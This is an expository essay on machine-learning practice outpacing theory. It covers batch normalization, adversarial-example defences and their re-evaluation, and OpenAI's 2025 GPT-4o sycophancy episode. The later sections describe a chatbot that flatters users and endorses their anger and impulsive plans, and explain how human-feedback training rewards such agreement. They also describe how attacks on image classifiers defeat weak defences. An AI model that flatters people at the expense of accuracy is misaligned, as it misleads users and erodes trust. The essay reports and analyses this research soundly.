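| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's account of lenses, 1611 | Medieval studies of refraction |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Experiments on air pressure |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | The Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests, 1901 |
| Radio, 1890s | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1860s |
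| Electronic computer, 1940s | Computer science as an academic field, 1960s | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 |

Radio is the weakest example, because Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before Hertz produced any, and information theory is about a different matter, how much information a signal can carry. The steam engine is the strongest, since engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century before Carnot. But Watt improved the engine by measuring how much steam a model used, not by blind trial and error. He found that the model wasted most of its steam by heating and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke, so he added a separate condenser. The Wrights likewise tested about 200 small wings after finding that published lift figures were unreliable. Neither Watt nor the Wrights had a full theory, but both did the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi asked for.

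LeCun also picked inventions that succeeded. In alchemy, practice ran ahead of theory for many centuries, and much of the effort went into something impossible. His examples do show that a lack of theory is no reason to abandon a method that works. That was his main worry, because he thought researchers had once abandoned neural networks for that reason. But the examples don't settle how much effort a field should put into explaining the methods it already has.

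Rahimi and LeCun agreed on more than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi grants that alchemical approaches "speed us up" and fix immediate problems. He says the trouble is mainly with teaching, because newcomers see whole systems that work and can't tell which parts matter. According to Synced, LeCun accepted this but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks existed, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. This version of the difficulty explanation doesn't rule out what Rahimi requested, because astronomers can predict the motion of three bodies quite well by computer without such a formula.

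The Windows on Theory post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* answers LeCun's complaint that theorists study only the methods they can already analyse. The post concedes that this would be a poor way to choose a practical tool, but argues that it makes sense for someone trying to understand an unfamiliar subject to start with the methods they can analyse and work outwards.

### Can safety-critical uses wait for theory?

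Rahimi argued that the matter was urgent because machine learning already affected healthcare and public debate and might affect elections. He said such systems should rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". If theory usually arrives decades after an invention, patients may come to harm in the meantime.

This argument works for some kinds of knowledge but not all. Doctors still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but they have learned from trials and long experience which doses are safe. A hospital using an image classifier can likewise do without knowing why batch normalization shortened its training, but it needs to know what the classifier will do with images from a new scanner.

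The formula alone answers part of that question. Suppose a network has stored the mean of 5 and variance of 5 from the earlier example, and a new scanner adds 10 to every value. The unit now produces 12, 14, 16 and 18. Normalizing these with the stored figures gives roughly 3.1, 4.0, 4.9 and 5.8, all far outside the range that the next layer saw in training. An engineer can predict this fault and check for it without deciding whether covariate shift or smoothness explains why batch normalization works. Rahimi's argument is much stronger where nobody can make such predictions and trials can't cover the conditions a system will meet.

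### Pace, reviewers and rigour

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses batch normalization as an example of speculation that readers mistake for explanation. The 2015 paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, the change in distribution it described, so it was unclear what evidence would count against its claim. Later authors nevertheless cited internal covariate shift as a well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that researchers often change several things at once without testing which one helped. In one case, a series of improvements credited to new network designs turned out to come from better tuning, and a design hardly changed since 1997 outperformed all the new ones when they were tuned equally well.

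Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes. Strong results make authors and reviewers tolerant of weak arguments. The field had grown so fast since about 2012 that experienced reviewers were scarce and overworked. Journalists and investors rewarded exciting claims, and investors sometimes funded a company on the strength of a single paper. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations because reviewers tended to take them as a sign of depth.

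Lipton and Steinhardt label this part of their article as speculation. Their evidence is a set of examples, including several from their own papers, and their personal experience with reviewers and investors. They mostly chose examples from established researchers to avoid embarrassing students. The examples show that these faults occurred in prominent work, but without a count of papers from different years, they can't show that the faults were becoming more common or that reviewers or money caused them.

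In the same year, D. Sculley and colleagues made a similar argument in a short position paper, "Winner's Curse?". They suggested that rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results, gave examples where they thought this had slowed progress, and commented on the incentives involved. Their paper too relied on selected cases, without the measurements that later studies of benchmarks have attempted.

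The case for speed is reasonable. Lipton and Steinhardt report that readers of their drafts objected by comparing research to a training method that takes many quick, inaccurate steps and still reaches its goal sooner than one that takes careful steps. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. The tests would each have required a lot of computation, and Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for them was perhaps not worthwhile. But they reply that such checks take only a few extra days for most papers.

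### Why the test took three years

Engineers adopted batch normalization because it worked, and they would very probably have done so without deadlines or competition to publish. It also kept working on networks and tasks its inventors hadn't tried, which supports the explanation that it spread because it was effective. In July 2025 ICML, another leading conference, gave Ioffe and Szegedy its own Test of Time award.

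Incentives better explain why the account of batch normalization went untested for so long. The MIT experiments used a small network and a freely available image dataset, so neither cost nor difficulty explains the three-year wait. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers undervalue experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, which discourages people from doing them. Santurkar and colleagues did publish at NIPS, but their paper contained theorems as well as experiments, and its main argument didn't depend on the lemma that turned out to be false. It would be unfair to assume that they added the theorems to please reviewers, though Lipton's story about the equations shows why a researcher might.

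Even so, three years is not very long, and the researchers who ran the test had ordinary support, including grants from the National Science Foundation and an award from Google. They cited Rahimi's speech and thanked him and Recht for comments on a draft, so public criticism may have encouraged the work. Satisfaction with a tool that worked could also have delayed the test, even without pressure from funders or reviewers.

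The case also complicates the incentive explanation, because reviewers who like technical depth don't reward unexplained patches, though they may reward a plausible explanation that nobody has checked. Nothing shows that Ioffe and Szegedy wrote theirs to please reviewers, and they may simply have believed it. Other researchers who believed the covariate shift explanation would have had little reason to try rescaling methods that made distributions less stable. Those methods worked about as well as batch normalization but seldom better, so the mistake probably did little harm to engineering.

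## Defences against adversarial images

While batch normalization was spreading, researchers also published many methods for protecting image classifiers from images altered to fool them. Other researchers retested some of these methods and found that most did not work, although their inventors had tested them and reviewers at leading conferences had accepted the results.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the altered version must stay close to the original by some agreed measure. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels square, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a truck. Each picture is stored as 3,072 numbers, three colour values from 0 to 255 for every pixel, and the usual rule lets an attacker change each number by up to 8. People rarely notice changes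 that small. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard network that labels 94.78% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% after an attack within this limit.

Security is one reason to study adversarial images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, gives another. Small alterations can make even a classifier that outperforms people less accurate than the least informed person, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way than people do.

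### Why a weak test flatters a defence

Researchers measure a defence by attacking it. For each test picture, they search for a permitted alteration that makes the classifier mislabel the picture. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly after this search. A search may fail because no such alteration exists or because it missed one, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better search could lower it.

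Nobody can try every alteration, because with up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 colour values, the number of possibilities has about 3,780 digits. Most searches follow the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each colour value changed slightly. A defence can make the gradient useless, by accident or by design, without removing the harmful alterations, so the search gets stuck and the defence looks strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack method works, since an attacker needs only one.

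### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, leaving out two that offered mathematical proofs. Nine remained, although the inventors of one regarded it as a way to detect altered pictures, not as a defence. The group attacked each one only under the conditions its inventors had set. Six failed completely and a seventh failed partly. All seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from altered pictures.

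Some defences did much worse under stronger tests. One team had combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding colours, and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% with the team's own test, but only 30% with a stronger one. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the new encoding had apparently made the classifier weaker. Another team had dismissed a more thorough test as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran one, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

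Researchers acted on much of the criticism. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no researchers proposing a defence in 2017 had tested it with an attack designed specifically for it. About a third had done so in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and found attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, with most of the defences giving no protection at all.

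Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, and when they expected several to fail in the same way, they took only one. The thirteen defences aren't a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was useless. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected. They also contacted all the inventors before submitting their paper. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

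Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way researchers tested their defences, since the tools for a proper test already existed. Their own attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The group suspected that earlier critics were partly responsible, because they had published successful attacks without showing how they found them. Many of these defences did less than a patch would, because they hid a known fault from the test instead of removing it.

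### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training owes much of its success to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by stating exactly what a defence should achieve. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. They wanted a low loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

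min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of permitted alterations, δ is one of them, and E is the average over all pictures. For each batch, the training program searches for the alterations that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered pictures. If the worst-case loss for a picture is close to zero, no permitted alteration of that picture can make the classifier mislabel it.

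The search for the maximum is the weak point, because nobody can carry it out exactly. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. It ended at many different alterations, all with nearly the same loss. The group inferred that following the gradient was unlikely to find an alteration with a much higher loss, and predicted that a classifier trained against this search would also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

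This was a prediction about attacks that nobody had tried yet, and later results supported it. The group had measured 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its strongest attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% the following year. The group had also posted its networks online and invited other researchers to break them.

Worst-case training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also required large networks, because very small ones learned to give every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but they did much better on handwritten digits and hoped that robust networks were within reach.

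The team with the new colour encoding also started from a theory, that networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs too linearly, but this wasn't enough. Mądry and colleagues differed in specifying which alterations a classifier should withstand and making it easy for others to prove them wrong. However, training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against other kinds, and their formula doesn't explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool.

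### A proof for small alterations

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the search with a proof. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the next most common. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

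R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst effect this shift could have on any classifier with these probabilities. In this example, an alteration of size d cannot reduce the top label's probability below Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. This lower limit is about 75% for d = 0.3 and 50% for d = 0.64, where another label could tie with the top one. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

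The method measures the size of an alteration by putting colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring all the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers changing one value by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8, as the usual rule permits, produces an alteration of size 1.74, which the guarantee in the example doesn't cover. Nor does it cover a rotated picture or different lighting, unless the total change is very small.

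The guarantee also means only that the label won't change, so it can apply to a picture the classifier has labelled wrongly. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee. If the result was too close, the program gave no answer.

Certifying one full-sized photograph took 110 seconds. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method gave a correct, guaranteed answer for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The classifier behind the 49% figure got only 67% of unaltered photographs right.

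The proof makes no assumptions about the underlying classifier, so engineers can apply it to networks of any size, but for the same reason it gives no insight into those networks. Smoothing predicts what will happen in untried cases, as understanding should, but it doesn't explain why the original network was vulnerable.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Before 2019, researchers tended to see adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the huge number of possible pictures or by accidents in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that classifiers were responding to real patterns. Four of the group's six members, including Ilyas and Santurkar, had also worked on the test of batch normalization.

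The group defined a feature as any number that can be calculated from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a two-class task, dogs might have the label y = +1 and cats y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. For example, a faint texture that averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats has a usefulness of 0.5. If an attacker can shift it by 0.7 without anyone noticing, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the texture misleads the classifier.

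To find out whether such patterns exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier would mistake it for something else, then changed its label to match the mistake. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection seemed mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It could have learned to recognise real cats only from the faint pattern added to pictures of other things. If adversarial alterations exploited only the quirks of one network, a new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

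In a second experiment, the group rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When the group used a standard classifier's features instead, the new classifier was accurate without an attack but had almost no robustness.

Before these results, researchers had been asking what was wrong with the networks and how to repair it. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well, so people have to decide which patterns they want it to use. This would also explain why an alteration designed for one network often fools another, since both probably learned the same patterns. And it implies that robust classifiers will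 usually lose some accuracy, because they have to ignore useful information.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation is incomplete, citing adversarial examples Preetum Nakkiran had constructed that don't use these patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are as useful as ordinary ones, which should also let a network learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures. The explanation also didn't provide an easy fix, because Ilyas's group needed one robust classifier to make the training pictures that produced another.

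A newer theory attributes adversarial images to the wide variety of pictures that a network puts under one label. Salvatore and colleagues considered all the possible pictures that a network would classify as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent ways they vary. Natural pictures of one class vary in about 10 ways, but the pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network puts in that class vary in about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. They form a region so large that it comes close to every other picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. If the theory is right, more robust networks should have smaller regions that lie farther from a random picture. The group found both patterns across 18 networks, though even in the most robust ones the pictures still varied in about 250 ways. This is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't prove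 that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

### How robust classifiers are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises its results for 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The table gives averages for three of the leaderboard's contests.

| Pictures | Largest change per colour value | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
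|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under a slightly different attack in 2017, so robustness has improved substantially. But robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, as one would expect from Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that they were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

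A standard test makes it harder for inventors to overestimate a defence by testing it with a weak attack. But a fixed test can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for that defence would find. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks, so even RobustBench's scores are upper limits on robustness. A high score also doesn't mean that a classifier categorizes images as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

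In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They set a record of 74% accuracy under attack, using 300 million artificial training pictures. From the trend across many smaller training runs, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips.

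People also scored only about 90% in the group's small study, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, since part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from a fault in the test. The best classifier still scored about 15 points below people.

### Deadlines or difficulty?

The link between these failures and publication deadlines is indirect. Tramèr and colleagues blamed poor testing methods and didn't mention deadlines, and neither re-evaluation measured how long inventors had spent testing their defences. Incentives could plausibly have contributed, because researchers who break their own defence may have nothing to submit. That gives them a reason to stop looking for flaws too soon, especially when a deadline is near.

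The re-evaluations offer only weak evidence that funding and deadline pressure caused the inventors' poor testing. Outsiders, who had nothing to lose by breaking a defence, found failures that the inventors had missed. But these outsiders were also among the most experienced attackers in the field, so they may have succeeded because they were more skilled. Inventors also did far more testing in 2020 than in 2017, while still facing conference deadlines, and their defences kept failing, which suggests they lacked know-how more than time. Requiring an independent attack before publication could catch weak tests whether the cause is pressure or lack of skill.

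The explanation that the problem is hard has better evidence. Mądry and colleagues had a clear theory, later researchers had much more computing power, and the best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of slightly altered pictures from a very simple collection. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade. They say researchers have struggled to fully understand why the weakness exists, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. They expect defences for language models to be even harder to build and judge, because nobody can define success as precisely. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on both re-evaluations, so these verdicts aren't independent.

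Their assessment of how far the problem is from a solution seems right, but researchers have learned a good deal from the work on images. They now know why many early tests gave misleading results, they can prove that some small alterations are harmless, and they have at least a partial explanation of what the networks respond to. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a paper is meant to improve security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. For understanding, they favour narrow problems with exact definitions, such as the limit of 8 on each colour value.

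Adversarial training became the most widely studied defence largely because it kept working when other researchers attacked it, which fits the effectiveness explanation. The case is unusual because adversarial training also had a clearer theory than most of its rivals. Researchers who wanted a robust classifier therefore had little to gain by choosing a quick fix over it, provided they tested both properly.

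## OpenAI's release schedule and the 2025 sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update and got good results. But researchers had described this fault, known as sycophancy, 18 months before the release. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

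### How human feedback can reward agreement

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

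The reward model learns which answers people chose but not their reasons. If people sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with them, agreement earns a higher score, and the chatbot learns to agree with users more often, even when they are wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Meta and their own employer, Anthropic. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

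To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the group examined 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive, and the group used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. People favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. No single feature made more than about a 6% difference to the probability that an answer was chosen.

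Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually outscored the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning. When Sharma and colleagues instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, two kinds decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that earlier training stages contributed too.

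This understanding was partial, since researchers knew that rewarding users' approval could produce flattery but couldn't predict how much. The risk was probably greater in a live product than in the experiment, because a person who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is usually judging a reply to their own question. The experiment's raters were judging someone else's misconception, which the group expected to make them more reliable.

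### The April update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April 2025, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is the source for most of what outsiders know about the update. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and preferred the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

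GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had given it five major updates in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them.

The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and recent data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

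Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user approval has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user approval would both pass if tested separately, but together they would favour flattery.

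Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's chat performance, personality, and abilities such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

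Some of the staff who tested the update thought the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured either. Managers had to weigh good scores and happy users against the testers' unease. They decided to release the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

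The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could do better in the trial, just as it had earned more thumbs-up in training. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the flawed update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

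### What OpenAI repaired and what it explained

OpenAI was right to restore the old version. Like Google's removal of the "gorilla" label, the rollback didn't require a theory of what had gone wrong. It undid the whole update, including any improvements, without showing which change was at fault.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the model much better than it explained the model's behaviour. It identified the missing test and admitted that it should have paid more attention to its staff's doubts, but it offered only an "early assessment" that each training change may have contributed to the sycophancy. A proper test would train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. The three changes OpenAI named allow eight combinations, including the one with no changes. Neither post mentions such an experiment.

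OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. It would let some users try new models early and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

These improvements to testing are sensible and should help OpenAI catch the next flattering model, but an engineer couldn't use them to identify which training change is likely to produce one.

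### Later research on the cause

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

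In a simple case, every answer that endorses a user's false belief earns Δ more than every correction. If the model originally endorsed the belief with probability p, it will now do so with probability

p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, the usual formula for such comparisons gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 3, training on this mild preference nearly doubles a model's rate of agreement, from 30% to 59%. A model that starts at 1% reaches about 3%. If raters prefer corrections, Δ is negative and training reduces sycophancy.

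Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model agree more. An engineer could use this penalty as a quick fix, but the researchers also explain why it should work.

Amplification can only strengthen a tendency that already exists. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for such a tendency in three small models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. One of their tests measures how often a model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise when giving personal advice.

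| Model | After training on general text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of this sycophancy was present before the models learned from human preferences. Across the group's three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Results differed between tests. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 93.5% in its final version. Most of that increase came from the last training stage, which rewards answers a program can check.

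Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Commercial chatbots trained on human preferences had also written many of the fine-tuning examples, so those preferences could still be the original source.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. In three collections of comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where the user was right. The exceptions matter more for OpenAI's account. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for voting on answers, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to represent diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly preferred less agreement.

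Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most similar of the three groups to people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT. That makes OpenAI's suspicion about its new feedback signal more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Memory is another plausible cause, though OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy only in some cases and had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Putting a conversation with a different person there also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. OpenAI had listed more personalisation among its remedies in April 2025, but it mainly meant settings that users choose for themselves, which may not have the same effect as an automatic profile.

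The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Early training can make a model sycophantic, preference training can then increase or reduce the sycophancy, and information about the user can trigger it. But none of the researchers could retrain the April version of GPT-4o, so they can't say which of these causes mattered most in that model.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI had once promised a large amount of computing power for slower research. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. One reason for the project was that human feedback depends on people judging answers, and they wouldn't be able to judge such a system's work. People had the same problem on a smaller scale with the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues'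 study.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew the team's situation from running it, but he had also just left after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

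Fortune went further, reporting that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests. That claim rests on unnamed sources, and it is hard to check because the promise set no amount for any particular year.

The team did produce some understanding in its short existence. In June 2024 OpenAI published work by former members that broke down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million recurring patterns, some of which people could interpret. This was mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Nobody knows whether three more years would have produced a way to predict sycophancy. Leike's account is still fairly good evidence for the incentive explanation, because it describes researchers who wanted to continue but lacked resources their employer had promised.

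### From months of testing to days

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophancy update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report relied mainly on eight unnamed people familiar with the testing, who said that some testers had less than a week to check the o3 model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One unnamed GPT-4 tester recalled that some of that model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

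OpenAI didn't dispute that testing had become shorter. It said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a known test, but it helps much less with what the GPT-4 tester described, which was people finding an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

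The report concerned dangers such as help with biological weapons, so it isn't direct evidence about the sycophancy update two weeks later. OpenAI didn't mention a deadline or complain of too little time in either of its posts. Its problem was a missing test, and repeating the existing tests for six months would still have given good results.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The main reasons it gave were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's risk policy.

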